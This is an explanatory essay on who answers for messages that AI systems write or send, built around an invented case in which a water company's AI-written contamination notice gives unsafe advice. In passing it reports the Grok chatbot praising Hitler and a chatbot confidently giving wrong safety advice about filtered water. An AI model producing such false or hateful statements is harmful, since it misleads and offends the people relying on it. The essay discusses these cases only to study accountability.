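# Who Answers for What AI Says: Human Responsibility for Communication Made with AI

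## What it means to delegate a communicative decision

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system writes, alters or sends messages on someone's behalf. It ranges from spelling correction on a phone and suggested email replies to organisations using AI to produce thousands of letters, public notices and answers to customers. When such a message misleads or defames somebody, or gives bad advice, someone has to answer for it. Under the human accountability principle, a widely held view, people may hand tasks to an AI, but a person or an organisation remains accountable for the result. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers dispute parts of this view, and they often mean different things by "responsible".

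*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) gives the field its usual definition, which is communication between people in which a computational agent works on behalf of one of them by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to reach some communicative or interpersonal goal. Researchers still use this wording, and *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) applies it to messages people draft in ChatGPT, which was released almost three years after the definition was published.

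Hancock and colleagues' definition covers only AI that acts "on behalf of" someone, so it leaves out conversations with assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which represent nobody else. They also exclude the algorithms that rank posts in a news feed, because including every such algorithm would make the definition too broad to guide research. For questions about responsibility, both exclusions need to be slightly narrower, because a chatbot on a bank's website speaks for the bank even though it represents no individual, and a platform that ranks or deletes posts decides whose words reach whom, even if it writes nothing itself.

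In all these cases, people delegate a communicative decision, which is a choice about whether to say something, what to say, to whom and in whose name, or about whether to remove or rank what others say. Most such decisions are trivial. Someone who taps a suggested reply lets the software propose the wording but still decides whether to use it. Someone who sets up automatic birthday wishes also gives up control of the wording and timing, and may not know that a message has been sent. Hancock and colleagues call this dimension autonomy, and compare it to the relation between a principal and an agent, in which the principal gives the agent some authority to act for it.

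Like users, developers make communicative decisions. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that said "um" and "mm-hmm" while booking an appointment by telephone and did not disclose that it was a machine. Google had made the decision about disclosure before the call.

### A water company and its notices

An invented case shows who the parties are. A water company finds bacteria in a reservoir that serves 10,000 homes. The company has bought access to an AI system that writes and sends customer messages. A communications manager types an instruction, the AI writes a contamination notice, an employee looks it over, and within the hour it has gone to every home. One line wrongly tells people that water from a jug filter is safe to drink without boiling. Some of them drink it and fall ill.

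The firm that developed the AI and sells it is the provider. The water company, which put the AI to use, is the deployer. It is also the sender, because the notice carries its name. If the company had hired a mailing agency to run the AI, the agency would be the deployer, but the water company would still be the sender. The employee who looked over the notice is the human reviewer. Suppose this employee had ten minutes for the job and no copy of the health advice the notice should have followed.

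### Five kinds of responsibility

The question of who is responsible for the wrong line is really several questions. In the 1960s, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the main senses of "responsible", and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his list to cases in which a machine produced the output. Five senses matter for communication: causing an outcome, having a duty, being accountable, being blameworthy and being liable.

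Causal responsibility is the weakest kind. Porter and colleagues ask only whether someone or something was *a* cause of the outcome. They use a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. Combined with households' trust in their water company, the AI's output, the manager's instruction, the reviewer's approval and the act of sending were enough to make people ill. Without any one of these four, the set would not have been enough, so each was a cause. The bacteria were a cause too, which indicates that causation alone settles little about blame. The entry *Moral Responsibility* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that nobody had reason to expect, and who may deserve no blame for it.

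Porter and colleagues distinguish tasks from duties, which are things a person ought to do because of a role, or because morality or law demands them of everyone. The AI has the task of writing the notice, but on their account it has no duty to get it right, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. Their reason is that an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion by pointing to a lack of consciousness or understanding. Porter and colleagues also propose criteria for whether an organisation has assigned a role fairly. The role should be clearly stated, suited to the context, achievable with the support on offer, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The reviewer's role is not achievable, because nobody can check a safety instruction against advice they have never seen.

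In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public-administration scholar Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about European Union institutions, but the definition fits a water company well enough. A regulator can demand its records, a court can order it to pay, and a parliamentary committee can summon its chief executive. Customers' groups can also press for an explanation, though they have fewer formal powers. One of its engineers may have to appear before a professional tribunal. These forums apply different standards, so an explanation that satisfies the court may not satisfy the customers.

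Each part of the definition excludes something that is often mistaken for accountability. If the company published the AI's complete logs on its website, that would be transparency, which Bovens considers only a precondition for accountability because publication does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine the logs. Orders and rules issued beforehand are control. Giving an account without the possibility of consequences is just supplying information. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen are often good at getting redress, even though in many countries they cannot formally punish anyone.

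Bovens also describes the problem of many hands, which the water company shares with any large organisation. So many people contributed to the result that an outsider cannot tell who did what. A forum can respond by holding to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Courts and regulators often choose the organisation, which spares them from working out each person's part. Bovens considers the proportionate approach fairer to individuals, though it takes the forum more work. So even when an organisation has answered for what happened, the demand that a human answer may remain unmet.

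Official documents use these terms more loosely. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* treats accountability as the expectation that organisations and individuals who develop, deploy or operate AI will keep their systems working properly and be able to demonstrate it, for example through documentation or audits. This keeps accountability separate from liability, but the Carnegie Council's *AI accountability* defines the term as making sure that responsibility for bad outcomes "can be assigned to liable parties", which combines three of the five senses. The difference between accountability and liability matters in practice because a company can pay compensation without explaining what went wrong, or give a committee a full explanation without owing anyone money.

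Blameworthiness means deserving moral criticism. Philosophers usually think it requires control over the act and some awareness of what one was doing. Porter and colleagues add that the person must have fallen short of a duty or a standard of care. (They call the result "moral accountability", using "accountability" differently from Bovens.) Nobody at the water company knew about the wrong line, but someone there may still be to blame, because most philosophers think that ignorance excuses only when it is not itself the person's fault. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a man who presses what he takes to be a light switch and starts a treadmill with a woman standing on it. He did not know what the switch did, but he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread. A manager who decides that safety notices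 need no proper check is in much the same position.

Some philosophers hold that the earlier failure is blameworthy only if the person was aware at the time of doing something wrong, which would excuse a manager who never thought to check. Critics object that people could then avoid blame by deliberately not thinking about whether they were doing something wrong.

Liability is a legal duty to stop, correct or pay for a harm. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the main route to liability in cases like this is negligence. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covered. Other routes don't require personal fault. An employer can be liable for its employee's negligence, and a manufacturer for a defective product, even if neither did anything that deserves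 moral criticism. People can also be careless without being liable. If every household had ignored the line about filters, the people who let it through would have been just as careless, but there would have been no illness to compensate.

### Handing over the task and keeping the accountability

The nursing profession distinguishes in detail between delegating a task and delegating accountability, because nurses delegate routinely. The Royal College of Nursing (RCN), the British nurses' union and professional body, defines delegation as giving a competent person the authority to carry out a particular task in a particular situation. The RCN says that the nurse who transfers this authority is still accountable for the decision to delegate and "remains accountable for the delegated task". According to NIPEC, a nursing body in Northern Ireland, the nursing code requires nurses who delegate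 to choose someone competent, supervise and support them, and confirm that the care met the required standard.

The person who accepts the task is also personally accountable, to patients, colleagues, the employer and the law. So when a nurse delegates to an assistant, the number of people accountable increases. It does not increase when the water company delegates to an AI, at least as the law now stands. The nurse's third duty is also much harder for the company to fulfil, because its staff can't check on 10,000 kitchens the way a nurse can check on a patient afterwards.

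Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define delegation differently in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind. They include the "transfer of authority, responsibility, accountability" in the concept itself, and they allow the recipient to be a human or an AI. Porter and colleagues, by contrast, regard talk of transferring moral duties or moral responsibility to an AI as illegitimate, and they warn that people and institutions can use it to play down their own duties and responsibility. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, the transfer would require a forum that could question the AI and consequences that the AI could in some real sense face. Without those, listing the AI as accountable in a contract or system diagram will have no effect.

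The framework's distinction between reversible and irreversible tasks is useful whichever side is right. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on authority for tasks that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to an outside recipient, than for reversible ones, such as drafting it. The wrong line in the notice harmed nobody until the notice was sent out.

### The human decisions behind the wrong line

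No one at the water company chose to tell people that filtered water was safe. But people did make four other decisions, and each could carry some or all of the five kinds of responsibility.

| Decision | Cause | Duty | Accountability | Blame | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To use the AI for safety notices (directors) | Yes, at a distance | To choose a tool fit for emergencies | Directors and company, to the regulator and customers | If they ignored known errors or never asked about them | Company, if the choice was careless |
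| What to instruct (communications manager) | Yes, if the instruction left out the health advice | To supply correct and complete advice | Manager to the company, company to outsiders | If the manager had the advice and did not pass it on | Company, for its employee's negligence |
| What to check (manager designs the check, reviewer performs it) | Yes, the check let the line through | To design a workable check, and to perform it | Both to the company, company to outsiders | Mostly the manager; the reviewer only for what ten minutes could have revealed | Company, for either one's negligence |
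| When to send (communications manager) | Yes, most directly | To weigh speed against accuracy | Manager to the company, company to outsiders | Little if delay was dangerous, more if there was time for a second look | Company, if sending then was unreasonable |

The liability column barely changes from row to row because the law generally lets an injured customer pursue the employer for what its staff did in the course of their work. The blame column varies far more. Blame is hardest to judge for timing, since people keep drinking contaminated water without a warning while the message is checked, and a manager might cause the harm by sending early and still have decided well. Some places also have laws on human oversight of AI, which add duties around checking.

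Before the water company became a customer, the provider had already decided what to test the system on and what to tell buyers about its errors. These decisions could also be causes of the illness and grounds for blame or liability, but they are easy to overlook afterwards. Porter and colleagues observe that blame and lawsuits tend to fall on the person nearest to the accident, whose failure to intervene is the most visible and who is often the easiest to sue. At the water company, that person is the reviewer, who had the least control of anyone in the table.

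The dispute is over who answers for the line itself, which the AI composed and no human picked. Defenders of the human accountability principle hold that a person or an organisation always does, and here they would name the water company. Others hold that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed, because no human had enough control or knowledge. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. There could be such a gap in blame even while the company remains accountable and liable. A third group argues that the AI itself could answer for the line, if it had the right capacities or the law gave it the right status. The last view is that the company that built the AI should answer for it, since that company shaped what the system would write and sold the system to people who could not do so.

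## The case that a human or organisation must always answer

The human accountability principle has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, whenever a message made with AI does harm, a named person is to blame. The weak form requires only that some person or organisation explain what happened, correct the message and compensate the people it harmed. The water company could satisfy the weak form without blaming anyone, by finding out how the line about jug filters got into the notice, telling its customers, and paying those who fell ill. To satisfy the strong form, a particular person, perhaps the communications manager, would have to deserve moral criticism for that line. Defenders of the principle rarely specify which form they mean, and much of what they write fits either.

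### From a management rule to an encyclical

Armies and management textbooks have taught since long before AI that a superior can delegate authority but not responsibility. A director who lets a subordinate sign contracts still answers to the board for them, and a nurse who gives a task to an assistant stays accountable for it.

A well-known slide, reportedly from an internal IBM training course in 1979, begins "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer "must never make a management decision". In *A computer can never be held accountable*, Willison (2025) found little evidence of the slide's origin. A Twitter user apparently first posted the image in February 2017 and dated it to 1979, and a flood destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding it. The slide may well be genuine, since branch offices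 apparently often produced material that nobody archived. But its date depends on the Twitter user's word, even though IBM's website has since quoted the line as coming from a 1979 training manual.

The slide also goes further than the management rule, which permits delegation but keeps the superior answerable. The slide forbids delegation to a computer, on the unstated premise that whatever makes a management decision must itself be accountable for it. Someone who accepts the management rule can reply that the manager who gave the decision to the computer is accountable, so there is no need to forbid it. Most later statements of the principle follow the management rule and prohibit delegating only the most serious decisions.

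Early guidelines on AI ethics disagreed about whether humans are always the only ones ultimately responsible. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of such guidelines, cites six documents for that view and one for holding AI accountable in a human-like way. It also found that the guidelines rarely defined responsibility or accountability. Some named developers as the responsible party, and others named designers, institutions or the industry.

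In November 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, according to UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The Recommendation asks states to write their rules on the basis that "ultimate responsibility and accountability must always lie with humans", as India Education Diary's *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement on the Ethics* reported. It also opposes giving AI legal personality, the status that lets a company own property and be sued. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian non-profit, lists two related demands in its summary: that it should always be possible to attribute ethical and legal liability to humans, and that states should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death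 decisions to AI. Despite the word "humans", the Recommendation also accepts existing legal entities, such as companies, as responsible parties. It leaves each state to apply these provisions itself.

The OECD's accountability principle is closer to the weak form. Its expectations of organisations and individuals depend on their role, the context and the state of the art. It calls on them to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that they can analyse an AI's output and respond to inquiries. The water company, for example, would keep the manager's instruction and the AI's draft, and record who approved the notice and when. Accountability also implies acting after a bad outcome to get a better one next time. An organisation could do all this without finding anyone to blame.

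Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject several times in 2026. In his January message for the Catholic Church's World Day of Social Communications, *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (2026), he accepted that AI can help with communication tasks but wrote that "no one can elude personal responsibility for the future we are building". He called on platforms to look beyond profit, developers to be open about their design principles and moderation systems, and media companies to clearly mark content that AI has generated or manipulated. These duties concern future conduct and do not settle who is to blame when a message has already done harm, so they fall short of the strong form of responsibility that the phrase "personal responsibility" suggests.

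His encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), followed in May. In it, Leo writes that AI systems "do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean". He quoted this passage on 30 October in an address to a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life. He added that giving AI legal personhood could hide the responsibility of the people behind it, and that anyone it harmed might then have only a "faceless entity" to deal with. The Vatican published the address in Italian as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was present and endorses the speech's five main points, reproduces them in English in *Report from the Vatican* (2026).

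Leo also said that certain decisions must never be delegated, which recalls the IBM slide. He then explained that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight", which leaves room for AI to contribute to them. Lastly, he called for institutions through which people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm, a position very close to the weak form.

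Four arguments recur in these texts and in the writing around them.

### An AI cannot give its own reasons or bear a sanction

1. To answer for a message, one must be able to give one's own reasons for it and to suffer consequences if those reasons are bad.
2. An AI can do neither.
3. Somebody must answer for every message.
4. Therefore a person or an organisation must answer for the messages an AI produces.

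The philosopher Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs defends the claim about reasons. In *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence*, a summary of his paper, Rigley (2022) explains that Heinrichs thinks being responsible means owing others a justification, much as a suspect has to provide an alibi. In his view, a machine can at best list the causes that led to its output. Today's chatbots will readily write a justification for any output, so his argument must assume that these justifications are not the AI's own reasons, which some philosophers dispute.

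In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (2026), the political scientist Allison Stanger and the security expert Bruce Schneier write that American free-speech law assumes a speaker whom others can persuade, shame or send to prison. A company can withdraw or retrain an AI, but on this view that does not penalise the AI.

But organisations fit these conditions awkwardly too. Nobody can jail a water company, and its reasons are those its directors and staff give for it. If it can answer for a message because people speak for it and a court can take its money, then an AI with legal personality, a spokesperson and an insurance fund might qualify as well. Leo's remark about a faceless entity is a reply to proposals of this kind. It is a good reply if there is nobody behind the fund for an injured person to question, but it applies equally to a shell company with no staff.

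*Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a medical article about AI in gastroenterology, argues that responsibility stays with health professionals and their institutions because AI has neither moral agency nor intentions. It adds that this should remain so however the technology develops. But the reason it gives would not apply to an AI that had moral agency. The claim that a human or organisation must always answer therefore needs either a different reason or an argument that no AI could ever be a moral agent.

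Heinrichs accepts that the AI cannot answer but still rejects the conclusion. According to Rigley, he thinks too many designers, engineers, data scientists and managers contribute to an AI system for any one of them to reasonably answer for what it does. He also thinks they cannot answer as a group, because all they have in common is their involvement with a machine. This is a serious objection to the strong form but much less serious for the weak form, at least in the water company's case, because the company is already a legal person with a board, and a regulator can question it whoever wrote the software.

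Heinrichs instead proposes dividing accountability by contribution, so that a data scientist might answer for a bias in the system but not for the whole output. Similarly, the communications manager could answer for leaving out the health advice.

*Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* quotes a related proposal from the AI ethicist Dignum, who says that AI applications are obviously not responsible and that the "socio-technical system" around them must be. The article itself favours distributing responsibilities across that system and delegating some of them to AI. Looking at the whole system is a realistic way to describe how errors come about. But a customer can't write to a socio-technical system and a court can't summon one, so the weak form still needs a person or organisation with a name and address.

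The argument therefore gives a reason to look beyond the AI, but it assumes that somebody must answer. If that claim is about blame, it is false in some cases. For example, bacteria can get into a well-maintained reservoir without anyone having done wrong.

### Using an AI is a human choice

1. People are accountable for what they decide to do and for the consequences they could foresee.
2. An AI writes or sends a message only because some person or organisation decided to use it.
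3. Therefore that person or organisation is accountable for the message.

Leo made a general version of this argument in October. He said that because humans develop AI, its future "depends on the choices we make", so people have a responsibility to guide its applications, change them and sometimes reject them.

These premises establish that the deployer is accountable for using the system and for the kinds of error the deployer could have expected, but not that anyone is to blame for each sentence. Even Stanger and Schneier, who want companies to be liable, point out that nobody at the company wrote, read or chose a chatbot's words before they reached the user. If an employer takes proper care in choosing a press officer who later tells a lie, the employer has to correct the lie, but the press officer is to blame for it. When an AI produces a falsehood, there may be no one in the press officer's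 position to blame.

An invented example shows how much the two forms can differ. Suppose the water company's AI answers 50,000 customer letters a year and gives wrong advice in one per thousand, while the staff it replaced were wrong in four per thousand. The directors know that about 50 customers will get wrong advice this year, compared with 200 before, but they can't know which 50. If they measured these rates and could find no safer method at a reasonable cost, it is hard to see what they should be blamed for. Each of the 50 customers can still fairly demand an explanation and a correction, because the company chose a system that it knew would sometimes be wrong. If the directors never looked into the error rate, they deserve blame for that failure, but not for having said what was in any of the letters.

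It also matters who made the choice. An office worker may be ordered to use an AI, and an email program may have suggested replies switched on by default. In a message to a United Nations summit in July 2025, reported in Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV* (2025), Leo placed responsibility first with those who develop, manage and oversee AI systems and said that users share in it. The argument from choice supports this division, but each party's share should depend on how much it decided. For example, a firm that orders its staff to send AI-written replies unread should bear more responsibility than the staff.

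### Disclaimers would reward carelessness

1. People take less care when others bear the cost of their mistakes.
2. If those who use AI could disclaim its words, the cost of errors would fall on the recipients, who can do least to prevent them.
3. The law should put such costs on those who can prevent the errors.
4. Therefore the law should not let those who use AI disclaim its words.

Suppose it would cost £300 to have a health specialist check the contamination notice, and the check would prevent, on average, £2,000 of harm to households. A company that has to pay for the harm will save money by paying for the check. If the company can say that the AI was responsible, it saves £300 by skipping the check, and its customers bear the £2,000 of harm.

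Stanger and Schneier argue that AI companies already defend a chatbot's output as protected speech when a state wants to regulate it. But when someone sues over that output, the companies blame the machine or the user's misuse, or say that no sensible person would have relied on it. Air Canada told a tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. Stanger and Schneier call the result "agency without accountability". They propose that companies that build or deploy an automated system should be liable for its outputs unless a human adopts them as their own statements.

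This argument is persuasive as a case for liability, but it fails as a case for blame because it concerns only the effects of holding someone responsible. If the water company sacked the reviewer, the next reviewer might well read more carefully, but the sacking would still be unfair to someone who had ten minutes and no copy of the health advice. The argument also gives little support to the part of the weak form that concerns explanation, since a company can pay compensation without explaining what happened.

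If the provider of an AI system could have prevented an error more cheaply than the company whose name is on the message, by testing the system on safety notices before selling it, the provider should bear at least some of the cost. Heavy liability can also make a sender too cautious. A water company that fears lawsuits might hold back an urgent warning until a specialist is free to check it.

Stanger and Schneier's exception for adoption gives providers an incentive to shift responsibility to their customers. A provider could require customers by contract to approve every message, then argue that a reviewer's hurried click had made the AI's words the customer's. The proposal would work only if adoption required more than a click, for instance that the reviewer had enough time and information to judge the message.

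### People are owed someone who stands behind the words

1. Those who tell others something and invite them to rely on it owe them a chance to question it, and a correction if it is wrong.
2. Only a person or organisation that stands behind the words can give them this.
3. Therefore anyone who sends an AI's words to others must stand behind them or make sure that somebody does.

Leo makes a religious version of this argument in his January message. He calls faces and voices sacred because God gave them to people, and notes that the Latin word for "person" evokes the sound of someone's voice. He fears that people will passively consume "anonymous products without ownership or love". The argument does not depend on the theology. A household that stops boiling its water because it read the company's assurance that filtered water is safe has a claim on the company for that reason alone.

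The chatbot Grok shows what goes wrong when no person or organisation answers for what an AI says. Stanger and Schneier write that after Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, its developer, xAI, blamed a code update that it described as separate from the model, and the public apology came in Grok's name. An apology usually commits someone to acting differently. Only xAI could change how Grok worked, so an apology from Grok left readers with nobody they could hold to that commitment.

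How much a recipient is owed depends on the message. Passengers who read an automatic notice about a delayed train do not assume anyone has personally vouched for it, and they have no complaint if the operator corrects its mistakes quickly, so the weak form is enough for them. But a widow who receives a letter of condolence from her husband's former manager expects the manager to have meant it, and an offer from the firm to correct any errors would miss the point. A patient reading a doctor's advice likewise expects a doctor to have thought about the case. These recipients are owed a particular person who answers for the message, and many professional codes require one.

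The argument applies less well to decisions about other people's words. If a platform's AI deletes a post, the platform may have told the author nothing, so it has no statement to answer for. The author needs a way to find out why the post was deleted and to have someone reconsider, which is closer to the institutions Leo called for in October.

This argument comes closest of the four to supporting the strong form, since it sometimes requires a named individual. But agreeing to answer for a message is different from being to blame for every mistake in it. Suppose a doctor checks an AI-drafted letter against the patient's records and misses an error that any competent colleague would also have missed. The doctor owes the patient a correction and an explanation, but deserves no blame. A doctor who signs the letter unread does deserve blame, however the AI came to make the error, because by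 signing they falsely assured the patient that a doctor had considered the case.

The reviewer at the water company gave the public no such assurance. Customers saw only the company's name on the notice, so the company owes them an answer.

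## The objection that nobody had enough control to be blamed

Even where a company owes its customers an answer, there may be nobody who deserves blame. This is called a responsibility gap. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the standard argument that learning machines create such gaps. It was published long before chatbots could write a convincing paragraph, and its examples are a Mars rover, an office lift, a cancer-detection program and a robot dog.

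### Machines that keep changing after their makers let them go

Matthias begins with ordinary machines, where he thinks responsibility follows control. The operator learns from the manufacturer's instructions what the machine will do, and accepts responsibility for the results by switching it on. If the machine does something the instructions did not describe, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

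His argument about learning machines can be set out in four steps:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently in the light of them.
2. A learning machine changes its own behaviour through contact with its surroundings, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control the particular things it does.
3. Often no expert can supervise it, because it is too fast, has better information than the expert, or would cost too much to watch.
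4. Therefore nobody can fairly be blamed for some of what it does.

Society could give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic. Otherwise it has to face the gap.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The lift learns by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how it works. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually cut waiting times overall, but it could not have predicted this mistake. Nobody would blame a technician on Earth for losing a remotely controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm when each signal takes 20 minutes to arrive. Matthias thinks learning machines will make such blameless accidents common.

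He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the argument look broader than it is. Liability does not always depend on control or foresight, so even if the argument is sound, it defeats only the strong form of the human accountability principle.

### A sentence that nobody wrote or read

Klenk (2025) observes in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that earlier disputes about responsibility often concerned systems with a well-defined job, such as diagnosing patients or driving cars. People now use AI to communicate and plan in many everyday settings.

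In two invented cases, customers ask the water company during the contamination whether filtered water is safe for a baby's bottle. One sends an email, and an employee has an AI draft the reply, reads it and sends it. The other asks the chatbot on the company's website at two in the morning. Both get the same wrong answer, that filtering is enough.

Nobody at the company wrote the chatbot's answer, and only the customer read it. Nobody could have checked it beforehand either. A language model composes text by repeatedly picking a likely next word, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get a correct answer one time and a wrong one the next. The provider and the company both gave the chatbot standing instructions, and the customer asked the question, but none of them chose the wording of the answer. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, similarly describes AI agents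 as unpredictable to both the developer and the user, even though the user wrote the prompt.

Matthias's lift keeps learning while it carries passengers, whereas the model behind a chatbot often stays the same between updates. The objection can still apply to chatbots. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that a system can be too opaque, or involve too many parties, for anyone to foresee its errors, even if it learns nothing in use.

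The argument largely doesn't apply to the emailed reply, because an employee read it and could have changed it. Matthias rejected the idea of having a human expert check the machine's work, arguing that nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available. That is true of his cancer-detection program, which he imagined being used in rural areas without a senior pathologist, but a program that drafts email is still useful when an employee checks every draft, since reading a draft is usually quicker than writing one.

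*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar contrast between two imaginary hospital systems. One proposes treatment plans, which a physician questions, adjusts and formally approves. The other sends patients instructions about their medicines after they leave hospital, and nobody reads most of them before they go out. A coordinator receives periodic reports on how many messages were sent and how patients rated them. A patient might well give a high rating to a clear, friendly message that contained the wrong dose, so these reports could miss the errors that matter most.

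People can deserve blame for a harm without foreseeing exactly what it will be. Matthias thinks statistics are no help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out errors. But a restaurant that leaves shellfish in the sun is to blame when a diner falls ill, even if it couldn't have known which one would. The water company could not have predicted the sentence about the baby's bottle, but anyone who runs a chatbot in 2026 ought to know that it will sometimes state falsehoods with confidence.

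### Blame for an earlier choice

A driver who is too drunk to steer has no control over the car when it hits someone, but people still blame the driver for drinking before driving. Philosophers call this tracing. It requires that the person controlled the earlier choice and had reasonable grounds at the time to expect the kind of harm that followed.

Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning of the dangers. He calls this "a different point", and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. He is right that selling a risky lift is a different act from stranding an executive. But a company that wants to answer questions about contaminated water can do so more safely by publishing a page of advice that a health specialist has approved and setting the chatbot to send people there.

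Tracing blame for the chatbot's answer therefore leads to the people who decided that it could discuss drinking water during an emergency and those who decided how much to test it. As with the company's AI-written letters, they are to blame if they never looked into its errors. But if they blocked the topic after thorough tests, and one customer's odd phrasing got past the block, there may have been no careless choice. In that case there is a gap in blame, though a much smaller one than Matthias feared.

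Tracing is less necessary for the email, because the employee usually had control when sending it. It matters when a manager allowed 30 seconds for each reply, since most of the blame then belongs to the manager.

Some recent writing supports looking for earlier choices. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (April 2026) attributes responsibility gaps to how people structure delegation, not to complexity as such. An article on AIhub warns that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the decisions people made about its training, permissions and use. But it also says that no single actor controls every link in the chain. This is a problem for tracing, because there may be dozens of earlier choices, each only slightly careless.

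### More than blame can go missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that there are at least four responsibility gaps and that Matthias described only one, the culpability gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. This gap worries them because people who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful, victims may find it harder to get compensation, and people with nowhere to direct their anger may look for a scapegoat.

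A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain to one another why they did what they did. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because it came from an opaque system. The employee who sent the wrong email is in the same position if the customer asks why the email said filtering was enough. The employee may clearly be to blame for sending it and still have no explanation except that the AI wrote it.

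The public accountability gap concerns governments. When an official decided each case, a citizen could ask that official for reasons. Software moves much of the discretion to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors and whose work the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of American welfare systems in which contractors could not or would not explain their software's mistakes. If such a system also writes the refusal letters, a claimant may get a fluent explanation that has little to do with how the decision was made.

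The fourth gap, in active responsibility, comes before any harm. People who build or use AI may not recognise a duty to prevent harm, or may lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. One example is a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their harmful effects are not her concern. Another is soldiers who know they must use an AI weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so, or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors. An employee has a similar problem if he knows that drafts need checking but his supervisor counts only how many go out.

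An organisation can do a lot about the last three gaps without settling the first. The water company could keep records of what its chatbot tells people, give someone the job of explaining the chatbot's errors, and train staff to refuse unsafe requests. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to treating any single measure, such as more explainable software or a new liability law, as a cure. They prefer to design the whole system of people and machines for "meaningful human control", so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and suits the abilities of the people in it.

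### Many hands, and a last pair of hands

The culpability gap is older than AI, because large organisations already had Bovens's problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI adds new contributors and makes each one's part harder to foresee. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the AI version is entirely either the problem of many hands or the old question of whether a group can be responsible as a group.

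Jiang and Naumov (2025) define the problem more exactly in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. They count people as responsible for a bad outcome only if they had an action available that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. There is a responsibility gap if nobody had such an action, and responsibility is diffuse if several people did, since each can then blame the others.

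In one of their examples, a dance team has to send a man and a woman in matching colours to an opening ceremony. Ann, Bob and Charles choose separately and arrive in red, white and blue. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so none is responsible for the team's disqualification. If Ann chooses last and can see what the men are wearing, she can always match one of them, so there is no gap because she would be responsible if the team were disqualified for not matching.

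Putting someone last does not always help. Jiang and Naumov discuss American states where a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor agree. If both refuse, neither could have saved the prisoner alone. Many companies handle corrections the same way. Suppose the water company can correct a public notice only if its lawyers and its communications department both approve, and both refuse. By this definition, neither is responsible for the missing correction, and no AI was involved. Jiang and Naumov also proved that checking for such gaps is computationally very hard in general, even when everyone acts only once, in a fixed order.

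The definition fits the reviewed email because the employee acts last and can always decline to send it. But it leaves out what people know. Jiang and Naumov describe an uncle who braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry that was too heavy to stop. Only the uncle could have prevented the collision, by driving on, so he alone counts as responsible, though few people would blame him. Similarly, a procedure that ends with a reviewer can leave no gap in responsibility under this definition and still make someone responsible who had no way of spotting the error.

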